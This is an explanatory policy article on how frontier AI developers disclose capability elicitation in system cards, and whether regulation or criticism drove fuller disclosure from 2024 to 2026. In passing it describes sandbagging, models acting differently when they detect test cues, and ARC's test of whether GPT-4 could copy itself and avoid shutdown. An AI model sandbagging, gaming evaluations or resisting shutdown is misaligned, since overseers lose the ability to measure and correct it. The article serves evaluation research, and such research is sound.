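# Regulation and public criticism as causes of fuller elicitation disclosure by frontier AI developers, 2024 to 2026

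## What a developer can disclose about elicitation

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, for instance helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided. They publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The tests often use private questions or unreleased versions of the model, so outsiders can rarely repeat them and depend on what the developer discloses.

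A model may score low on a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to draw it out. Elicitation is the work of drawing out an ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computing time or extra training. Under-elicitation is testing that draws out less than a capable user could, so the result understates what the model can do. Elicitation disclosure is what the developer tells readers about its elicitation and any under-elicitation.

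Between 2024 and 2026, criticism from outside researchers and new government rules put pressure on developers to disclose more. The rules were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies joined voluntarily in Seoul in May 2024; California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; and the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has its own definition of elicitation. The chapter came out in July 2025, weeks before the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August, and became enforceable in August 2026. Judging whether criticism or regulation changed developers' reports requires knowing what developers can disclose.

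### The levers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote a checklist on elicitation for its own researchers. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The checklist covers standard experimental practice, such as setting a baseline, running a pilot, and keeping test data out of the material used for tuning. It also covers what AISI calls craftsmanship, which includes finding and fixing egregious failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying prompt techniques until they stop helping. AISI acknowledges that its guidance on craftsmanship relies on norms that are still evolving.

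How hard testers should try depends on whom they stand in for. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats the test team as a substitute for a human adversary. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists they represent and have more skill, but they are not more skilled than the whole open-source community. Because that community's methods keep improving, the developer has to repeat the test as new ones appear.

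Prompting requires the fewest resources of any elicitation method, and it is also the easiest to overuse. A tester can ask the model to plan, to break a task into steps, or to answer in the format the grader expects. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns against refining prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, calling this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. Doing so makes the score overstate the model's ability. The guidance suggests, as a rule of thumb, exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70 to 80% of the set and keeping the remaining 20 to 30% unseen until the end.

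A developer can also disclose which tools and scaffold the model had. A model that can only write text cannot check whether its code runs, but one with a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access can. A scaffold is the software around the model that lets it use such tools, take many steps and correct itself. Scaffolds can also fail. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that AISI researchers found refusals and faults in tool use when they reviewed 6,390 transcripts of automated tests. Such problems can lower a score without revealing much about the model's ability.

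The number of attempts a model is given can change its result substantially. Suppose a model succeeds on 15% of single attempts. If attempts are independent, it fails all ten with probability 0.85^10, or about 0.20, so it succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 80% of the time. A developer could truthfully publish either 15% or 80%.

Real attempts are seldom as independent as this calculation requires. A model that lacks the knowledge for a crucial step on the first attempt will probably lack it on the tenth. Suppose the 15% is an average over a hundred tasks, and the model always solves fifteen of them and never solves the rest. Ten attempts then yield 15%, the same as one attempt. If the model instead solves half the tasks 30% of the time and never solves the other half, ten attempts yield about 49%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating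 Agent Reliability*, make the general point that an average pass rate does not show how the chances of success vary across tasks.

This clustering is easy to find in practice. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, ran eleven models eight times on each of 45 auditing tasks. The best model passed 69% of single runs. If each run had independently had a 69% chance of passing, the model would have passed all eight runs on about 5% of the tasks, but it did so on 44%. Its successes and, by the same arithmetic, its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. *UpSkill* (2026), a paper on making models vary their answers, gives a correction, which it describes as crude, that treats k attempts as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent attempts, where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. At a correlation of 0.3, ten attempts count as 2.7, and the invented model's 80% falls to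 about 36%.

So a reader cannot work out the ten-attempt figure from the single-attempt figure. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows by simulation that, even for one task, putting an estimated success rate into the formula gives a biased answer. The standard method is to run n attempts, more than the k of interest, count the c successes, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Only the developer has n and c. It also matters whether a user could tell which attempt worked. An intruder usually knows when a break-in succeeds, but a novice with ten laboratory protocols may not know which one is right.

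Testers usually cap the computing time for a single attempt in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that a score is one point on a curve of performance against compute, and that if the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, from roughly 2 hours of work for a skilled human to 14.

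Larger inference budgets raise scores much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models budgets far above the usual ones. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and by 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test. Large budgets can be affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, although the total rises with the number of tasks and repeats. AISI warned there that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a danger threshold. It wanted evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and noted that not all of them did.

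Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the task. It can remove behaviours that lower a model's performance, provided the training penalises them. Redwood Research lists ways it can fall short: demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few, and a model may do worse by copying a human than by following a non-human strategy of its own. Fine-tuning matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because attackers can fine-tune those models too.

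The last way to elicit more of a model's capability is to test a helpful-only version, which has no refusal training. A refusal scores zero, just as an inability does, and *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, lists distinguishing the two among the practices that make comparisons accurate. A helpful-only version is convenient because developers can use it for many tests, but it does not rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, if the model sandbags only on the few tests that matter. It also may not score higher. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point to two tests in an OpenAI report where the version with safeguards beat the version without, and they recommend testing both.

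### Five items and a scale

Agreed practice in this area is young. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency in early 2026, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Comparing system cards across companies and years therefore takes a short checklist that fits all of them:

1. The exact model version tested.
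2. The safeguards active during the test, and how testers adapted to them.
3. The elicitation techniques, in enough detail for a reader to judge them.
4. Results under alternative conditions.
5. What the developer says about remaining under-elicitation.

Items 1 to 4 follow STREAM's criteria 3(i) to 3(iii) and 4(iii). For item 1, a developer that tested only an earlier version of the model should estimate how much that version's abilities differ from the released version's. Item 2 includes attempts to get round the safeguards and how much effort went into them. The comparison in item 4 should involve changes that matter to safety, such as more or fewer safeguards or different tools. Drawing more samples under the same set-up does not usually count. A developer that made no such comparison can still earn credit by saying so and explaining why.

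STREAM has no separate criterion for item 5, but it is on the list because a developer can disclose the other four items and still omit the fact a reader most needs, for example that the success rate was still rising when the token budget ran out.

Each item gets a mark of met, partly met or not met. The invented passages below give an example of each mark on item 3 for a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

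| Mark | Invented passage | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Not met | "We tested the model extensively, using state-of-the-art elicitation." | The developer names no technique. |
| Partly met | "We prompted the model to reason step by step, gave it web search and a Python interpreter through a simple scaffold, and scored the best of five answers. We did no fine-tuning." | The methods are there, but not the prompt, the limits or how testers settled on the set-up. |
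| Met | "Two testers revised the prompt for three weeks on 40 practice questions; Appendix B prints the final text. The model had web search and a Python interpreter through the open-source ReAct scaffold in Inspect, with up to 2 million tokens per question at temperature 1 (the randomness setting). We scored the best of five answers against the answer key. We did no fine-tuning." | A reader can see how hard the testers tried and where they stopped. |

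The third passage could still describe poor testing, since two million tokens may be far too few for a hard task. Unlike the first passage, though, it gives readers enough detail to raise that objection. McCaslin and colleagues likewise grade only the reporting, and accept that a badly flawed evaluation can earn full credit if its flaws are visible.

A developer can improve its elicitation without disclosing it more fully, or the reverse. For example, a developer might raise its token limit from 2 million to 50 million and leave the wording of its system card unchanged. It would learn something new about its model, but its disclosure would not improve on the five items, and readers would probably attribute the higher scores to the new model rather than the new limit. Another developer might repeat last year's tests exactly and publish four pages about them. Its disclosure would improve on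 the five items, although it had learned nothing new about its model.

### Reasons to withhold detail

Developers can legitimately withhold some details of elicitation. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, works as well for an attacker as for a tester, and a full account of how testers got a model to complete a dangerous biological task may amount to instructions for the task.

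Publication can also make a test less reliable. Once questions and answers are online, later models may train on them or look them up during the test, and a high score then proves little. The International Network mentions keeping questions or answers private for this reason. Published prompts might also help a later model recognise that it is being tested, and the Network cautions that models may behave differently when they detect such cues.

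Developers also have a commercial reason to keep some elicitation methods secret. A scaffold or fine-tuning recipe that improves a model's performance in a test may do the same in a product, and competitors would want it. McCaslin and colleagues made it a design goal not to ask developers for proprietary methods.

These reasons can justify some gaps in the checklist, such as a missing prompt, a redacted question or a vague description of a scaffold. They seem a much weaker justification for leaving out the model version, the number of attempts, the token limit or whether safeguards were on, since none of these helps an attacker much or gives away a test question. For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's attestation in the system card. The developer then loses no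 marks for the omission, provided it confirms that it shared the specific information it left out.

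## How to tell the effect of a rule from the effect of criticism

Suppose a developer's 2026 system card gives the token limit for each cyber test, and its 2025 card did not. The two cards do not show whether the developer added the limit because a critic complained, because a rule required it, or for some other reason. However, criticism and rules should produce different evidence.

| | If criticism drove the change | If a rule drove the change |
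|---|---|---|
| Content | It answers the critic's specific point. | It matches the rule's wording. |
| Timing | It comes in the next report. | It clusters around the rule's date. |
| Companies | It appears whether or not the rule binds the company. | It appears mainly in companies that the rule binds. |

Research on facial analysis software offers some precedent for companies responding to the specific criticism made of them. In 2018 the *Gender Shades* audit publicly named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii for uneven error rates across sex and skin colour. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' software and found that all three had released new versions within seven months. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% on the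 same group. A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps on gender classification, for which both had already been publicly audited, and suggested that companies may fix only what auditors test.

A developer responding to complaints about a missing token limit would probably add the limit, but might say no more about fine-tuning than before. A developer following a rule would probably add whatever the rule lists, including items no critic had mentioned.

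### Comparing bound and unbound companies

Economists often estimate a law's effect by comparing firms that it covers with firms that it does not, a method called difference-in-differences. Take an invented checklist of ten criteria and two invented companies. The bound company meets 5 criteria before the rule and 9 after it, a rise of 4. The unbound company goes from 4 to 7, a rise of 3 with no rule to push it. If the bound company would also have risen by 3 anyway, it would have reached 8, and the rule accounts for only the last criterion:

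(9 − 5) − (7 − 4) = 1

Crediting the rule with all 4 would also credit it with the increase that both companies shared. That increase might be due to criticism, but it might equally be due to better models or competition, and the method cannot show how much of the 3 came from each.

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that both companies would have changed by the same amount without the rule, and no anticipation, meaning that the bound company did not start changing before the rule took effect. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) examines these assumptions together. Parallel trends would fail if, for example, critics had focused on the bound company, because their criticism might then have caused the extra criterion. Separating the two causes properly would require some companies that faced criticism but no rule and others that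 faced a rule but no criticism. Such companies are scarce because the largest developers face both.

There are also too few companies for a reliable statistical test. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated comparisons in which the treatment had no effect, so a standard test should have given a false positive 5% of the time. With 100 untreated units, the rate was 15% for five treated units, 22% for three and 84% for one. Methods for a single treated unit exist, but they typically need many untreated units or a long run of earlier observations, and neither is available for frontier developers. The scores are also so coarse that a reader who marks one criterion differently changes the estimate from 1 to 0 or 2.

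The dates of the rules also overlap. A system card from the spring of 2026 came out after the EU Code, the start of the AI Act's duties and SB 53, but before EU enforcement. A single rule can also have more than one plausible date from which to measure its effect. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* describes an EU duty to publish a summary of training data, which took effect a year before the European Commission could enforce it. In the meantime, some companies published only a paragraph or two. Comparing disclosures before and after the first date could miss an effect that the same comparison around the second date would find.

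For these reasons, the comparison is an aid to judgement, not a statistical estimate. Readers can use it to avoid crediting a rule with a change that companies not bound by that rule also made, but it cannot provide a reliable margin of error for any remaining difference between the two groups.

### What published studies have found

No published study appears to have separated the effects of regulation and criticism on elicitation disclosure. The closest is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The eight that had signed the EU Code, one of them only in part, scored an average of 11.2 points higher than the five that had not.

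That gap is weak evidence that the Code increased disclosure. It comes from a single year, so it may have existed before anyone signed. Companies chose whether to sign, and none of the scored companies from outside Europe and the United States did, so the gap may reflect existing habits or geography. Most of it came from disclosures about matters such as usage policies, which have little to do with elicitation. Without IBM, a signatory that scored 95, the gap shrinks to about 4 points. Wan and colleagues thought the Code had so far had minimal effect on how much companies disclosed, because it came out midway through their work and carried no penalties yet. They did see an effect on content, because Google had added harmful manipulation, a risk the Code names, to its safety framework.

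The index puts outside pressure on companies, and Wan and colleagues report that it led some to disclose more. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies published nothing about how they protected their models' weights from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed such measures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures are not a direct before-and-after comparison, but the index had specifically raised the point on which companies made new disclosures.

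Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared revisions of safety frameworks, not system cards, before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within thirty days. A reader could not clearly identify 60% of the changed commitments from the developer's own account across three revisions before the law took effect, and 67% across five afterwards. Disclosure did not improve by this measure, but Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions.

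*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, addresses a related question. It covers 68 cases in which Meta, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic delayed or withheld a model in those markets. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. It could compare each case with the American release of the same model. System cards usually don't allow such a comparison, because the developer publishes one version for readers everywhere.

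### Other explanations for a change

Companies often act before a rule takes effect. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a first look at the Act's impact on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, predicts that developers there will react from the date on which duties start to apply. A large company with a legal department may move sooner. Anthropic dated the first version of its Frontier Compliance Framework 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. In the invented example, suppose the company bound by the rule had originally met only 3 criteria and added 2 while preparing for it. The comparison would start from 5 and estimate the rule's effect as 1, when the true effect was 3. Earlier reports may not reveal the true effect, because a rise before the rule could reflect preparation, an unrelated trend or both.

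Some laws copy what companies already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine approaches to governing frontier AI, including six state bills, up to June 2026. CSIS found that modest bills that mirror industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and required a way to shut models down. SB 53, by the same senator, mainly requires developers to disclose their precautions. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to it in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. Illinois is an exception, because its approved bill kept compulsory outside evaluation.

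In SB 53, California's legislators call publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily (*OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules and compliance cases, reproduces the passage). So a company's report may match a law's wording because legislators took the wording from companies. Such a law should also change the leading companies very little and mostly affect those that lagged behind.

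Critics also help write rules. CSIS gives the example of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani helped lead the transparency index, helped write the Code, and was a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Bengio also reviewed its draft.

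Critics may ask for a rule themselves. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that regulation should make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that they had elicited the model's abilities adequately. If legislators adopted that proposal and a developer complied, its report would match both the critics' request and the rule. Treating criticism and regulation as alternative explanations would then be a mistake, because the criticism would have had its effect through the rule.

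Rising capabilities can increase disclosure without any outside pressure. A developer whose model is nowhere near a danger threshold can stop after a few simple tests, but one whose model is close has to try harder to rule the danger out, and then has more elicitation to report. Comparing companies bound by a rule with companies that aren't removes this effect only if both groups' models improve equally. They may not, because SB 53 and the EU AI Act both use computing power to decide which models to cover, so the bound companies will tend to have the strongest ones. A jump in capability can also prompt new rules. CSIS recounts that the White House began considering government review before release after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's reported skill at finding software vulnerabilities.

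Competition can spread a disclosure from one company to the next. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took the five middle places in their index, and suggested that large companies want to avoid a low rank but see little reward in a high one. If that is right, a developer may start publishing token limits just because its rivals do. When a company not bound by the rule copies one that is, the comparison understates the rule's effect. Suppose the unbound company copied one of its 3 new criteria from the bound company. It would have added only 2 without the rule, so the rule's effect on the bound company was 2 criteria, not 1.

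A rule may also change what developers tell regulators without changing their public reports. Under the EU Code, signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office, and the Code only encourages them to consider publishing such information. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. An outsider who saw no change in system cards could wrongly conclude that a rule had no effect. A rule could also reduce public disclosure if a company that used to publish more decides that the required minimum is enough. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that developers might similarly treat its own proposals as a maximum rather than a minimum.

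### Weighing the evidence

Timing is the weakest evidence for a particular cause. Almost any system card from 2026 follows several rules and several rounds of criticism, so its date is consistent with any of them being the cause. Dates are more useful for ruling causes out. If a developer disclosed its token limits before anyone had proposed a rule about them, a later rule was not the reason.

Matching content is somewhat better evidence, provided the match is distinctive. Google's use of "harmful manipulation" is stronger evidence of the Code's influence than a new paragraph on prompting would be, because critics, testing standards and rules all call for information about prompting. The strongest evidence is a match on a detail that only one critic or one rule had called for. Even then, someone has to check that the company was not using the phrase first.

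Differences between companies are stronger evidence, because they can rule out causes that affected every company. If two developers with similar models faced the same complaint and only the one bound by the rule changed its reports, criticism alone is a poor explanation. If both changed in the same way, the rule probably mattered less, unless one copied the other. With so few companies, though, one unusual company can reverse the result.

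The strongest evidence is a company's own stated reason, since only the company knows why it acted. But a company may want to take credit for a disclosure that a rule compelled, or may prefer citing a regulator to conceding that a critic was right. In Zhu's figures, readers could not clearly identify 70% of the commitments that companies had weakened, against 52% of those they had strengthened, which suggests that companies describe their own changes in a flattering way. A stated reason is more convincing when it names a particular provision or criticism, and when it doesn't make the company look good.

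Microsoft wrote in the changelog to its 2026 safety framework that it was adjusting how often it updates the framework "to align with regulatory obligations", an unusually direct explanation. It did not mention there that it had lengthened the interval for discussing improvements from six months to as long as twelve.

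## The Seoul commitments and reporting from May 2024 to spring 2025

The British and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists 16 signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government updated its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025 to note that more companies had joined. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia,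 Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

### What the companies promised

Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the full text, sets out the commitments in eight numbered paragraphs. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable without adequate safeguards, then monitor whether a model had crossed them and how close it was. If safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

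In Paragraph VII, the companies promised to be open about how they carried out the earlier paragraphs, except where publishing details would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges for itself whether an exception applies, but it should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as its home government. The companies also pledged to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly, and to explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks.

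The text does not mention elicitation, by that word or any other. It also does not ask companies to publish any of the five items, although it says their assessments should consider how well safeguards work. A demanding reader could still derive a duty to disclose elicitation, because a company cannot monitor how close a model is to a threshold if its tests draw out only half of what the model can do, and paragraph VII covers the risk assessment itself. But a company could also publish one sentence about each test and claim to have been transparent.

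This gap in the wording limits which later disclosures can be attributed to the Seoul commitments. If a developer starts to publish its token limits or prompts, the new passages cannot repeat the wording of the commitments the way Google's "harmful manipulation" repeats that of the EU Code.

The text also contains no penalty, names no supervisor, and sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model. Several people who welcomed the commitments expected more to follow, including Yoshua Bengio, who called them an important step in the UK government's press release but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. An earlier pledge gave some reason to doubt promises alone. Four developers had agreed to let the UK's testing institute examine models before release, but three had yet to provide access, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's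 *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Safety frameworks multiplied

The clearest change after Seoul was that more companies had a safety framework. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its first comparison, in August 2024, covered those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all adopted before the summit. By March 2025, METR (2025) had nine more to analyse, and it noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents in response to the commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the December edition of the comparison, lists the nine companies as Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

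The case for crediting the Seoul commitments with the new documents is fairly good. The companies had promised to publish this kind of document, most of the new ones appeared within about a month of the deadline, and all nine newcomers had signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers that had not signed, are not on METR's list. But three companies were already doing what the others promised in Seoul, so any effect on those three must have been small, and not every signatory complied.

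METR also found that all nine newcomers describe some form of internal or external accountability, six set capability thresholds and six give conditions for halting deployment. The Seoul commitments include all of these. Only four of the nine (Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon) express an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities, which the commitments do not mention, compared with all three of the original frameworks. The later frameworks therefore follow the Seoul text somewhat more closely than they follow their predecessors, although the numbers are very small and some companies had revised their frameworks by December 2025.

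A framework describes how a company plans to test its models in general, so a stated intention to elicit well does not count as elicitation disclosure. Readers have to consult the system card to learn how the company tested a particular model.

### Anthropic: Claude 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, two months before Seoul, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Both system cards cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously, and report tests under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

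| Item | Claude 3 (March 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Partly met: a version of Opus, the largest model, plus unnamed versions from earlier in training | Met: six snapshots, with results from the released model unless stated otherwise |
| Safeguards active | Partly met: a "lower-refusal" version, with no refusal rate | Partly met: helpful-only versions when available, but not always clear which test used one |
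| Elicitation techniques | Partly met: tools and repeated attempts, with further detail in another document | Partly met: methods for each risk area, but not the prompts |
| Results under other conditions | Partly met: a trial with and without safeguards, but no figures | Partly met: some scores by number of attempts or length of reasoning, none by safeguards |
| Remaining under-elicitation | Met: a general admission, with examples | Partly met: remarks about individual tests |

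On these marks, Anthropic gained on one item and lost on another. The marks are too coarse to show how much longer and more specific the later card is, especially on techniques. For Claude 3, Anthropic wrote that it had improved its elicitation over several rounds but did not describe most of the improvements. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* has a separate paragraph on elicitation for each risk area. In the cyber tests, the model had Bash, Python, a code editor, standard penetration-testing tools and a new tool for running several terminal sessions at once. It solved 13 of 23 easy tasks and 4 of 13 medium ones, with up to 30 attempts on most tasks and five on the largest network exercises. For biology, Anthropic used best-of-N sampling (generating N answers and keeping the best) but did not give N.

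The number of attempts had been a weak point in the Claude 3 card. Anthropic's warning sign for autonomy was a model that passed at least half the tasks, with a task counted as passed if the model succeeded in at least one attempt in ten. A model that succeeds on exactly 10% of independent attempts will fail ten in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and five in a row about 59% of the time. Anthropic said it ran fewer than ten attempts when the model repeatedly made no meaningful progress or when more attempts were unnecessary to rule out the threshold. This is reasonable, but Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts for each task.

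The newer card also gives more detail about which model versions were tested. Anthropic ran its biological uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, on an earlier snapshot than the one it released. It therefore checked that the released model's scores on the automated tests fell within the earlier snapshot's range. The Claude 3 card states only that one of the tested versions was "very close" to the final candidate.

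The older card gives a fuller account of what the tests might have missed. Claude 3 Opus scored lower than its weaker predecessor, Claude 2.1, on some experimental tests of biological design, and Anthropic took this as a sign that it might have under-elicited the newer model. It also suggested that better prompting and fine-tuning might solve some of the cyber failures. It expected that it could improve elicitation on autonomy and weapons-related tasks with more time, and said that its thresholds included extra margin for this reason. The 2025 card has narrower caveats, such as that one set of biology questions ran without search or bioinformatics tools, but the section on these tests contains no comparable general warning.

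Anthropic also stopped publishing comparisons of results with and without safeguards. In the Claude 3 uplift trial, people using the model without safeguards answered harmful biology questions slightly more accurately, and faster, than people with internet search alone, while the group using the safeguarded model showed no change. Anthropic gave no figures for that trial, but it did for the 2025 trials, in which outside participants scored 24% on average without the model and 50% with it. Everyone who used the model in those trials had it without safeguards, so the results cannot show what the safeguards prevented. For the cyber tests, Anthropic ran both the production model and a helpful-only version but published a single set of scores.

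Anthropic did not attribute the changes to the Seoul commitments. It said it tested early snapshots partly because the model had a new extended thinking mode, which lets it reason at length before answering, and the tests needed adapting. It said it was sharing more of its experience because most frontier models might soon be equally hard to assess, and it saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards. These reasons concern rising capability. Anthropic had already said in the Claude 3 model card, before the summit, that it hoped to publish more about the difficulty of elicitation. It attributed pre-release testing by the American and British institutes to separate voluntary agreements with them.

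One practice in the 2025 card does closely match the Seoul commitments. Anthropic withheld some biological thresholds and results as sensitive, but gave its complete assessment to its outside red-teaming and testing partners. Paragraph VII of the commitments allows such withholding and asks for something like this private sharing. However, Anthropic did not cite the paragraph, and a company worried about publishing dangerous information might well handle its results this way without any commitment.

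### OpenAI: GPT-4 and o1

The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) came out 14 months before the Seoul commitments and distinguished two versions of the model: GPT-4-early, which had minimal safeguards, and GPT-4-launch, which OpenAI released. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 for dangers such as help with weapons, but the card does not identify which version produced each finding. They reported, for example, that GPT-4 could shorten some weapons research by several hours compared with a search engine, and a reader can't tell whether the released version would have done the same.

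The most informative passage describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself, and found the model ineffective at these tasks. OpenAI cautioned against relying on this result because ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model and had not tested the final version, which had a longer context and solved some problems better. It concluded that ARC would need to do both before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

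OpenAI's 2023 card partly meets the first three of the five items and meets the fifth. It does not meet the fourth, because it shows examples of the two versions' answers side by side but does not compare their scores on a dangerous-capability test. So OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in early 2024 were both candid about under-elicitation before any of the rules existed, and the Seoul commitments did not cause that candour.

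OpenAI made clear progress on the fourth item with its o1 system card in December 2024. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) found that OpenAI gave detailed comparisons of o1 with and without its safeguards, including scores and descriptions of the methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, and called this a valuable precedent for the industry.

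Their paper appeared in March 2025, so it cannot have prompted the comparison. The Seoul commitments may have prompted it, but they do not ask companies to publish such a comparison. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety framework since 2023, is a more likely cause. It already set limits on the risk that remained after safeguards, which gave the company a reason to measure that risk. Many other factors, including a much more capable model, could also have contributed in the 21 months between the two cards.

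### How rare the comparison was

Bowen and colleagues compared the safety disclosures of six companies. They had an interest in finding gaps because they were arguing for a requirement to report both sets of results. However, they explain their verdict on each company, and most of the gaps are obvious.

| Company and model | What the company reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Results with and without safeguards |
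| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Results from a low-refusal version, with no definition of low refusal |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Results with safeguards only |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on chemical, biological and similar risks, with no indication of whether safeguards were on |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | A brief test of how often the model complied with harmful requests |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No safety tests |

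The entry for Anthropic is slightly too harsh, since the Claude 3 uplift trial did include a group with safeguards, although it was mentioned in only one sentence. For Meta, the problem extended to cybersecurity. The company described some tests as "without guardrails", but the model still refused requests, so some safeguards evidently remained.

The four companies at the top of the table had all signed the Seoul commitments, and the two at the bottom had not. The commitments may explain this gap, but so may older differences between the companies, and some of the reports, including the one on Claude 3, predate the summit. The variation among the signatories is more informative, because the same commitments allowed both OpenAI's detailed comparison and Meta's single sentence.

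A small experiment in the paper illustrates what readers miss when a company reports results only with safeguards or only without them. Bowen and colleagues gave four models about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. The questions are mild enough that the models rarely refuse, so the scores approximate ability without safeguards. The researchers then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10 to 15%. With 39 requests, GPT-4o's figure has a large margin of error, roughly 16 percentage points either way, but the gap between the models is much larger. Someone who saw only the ability scores would have judged the two models about equally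 risky.

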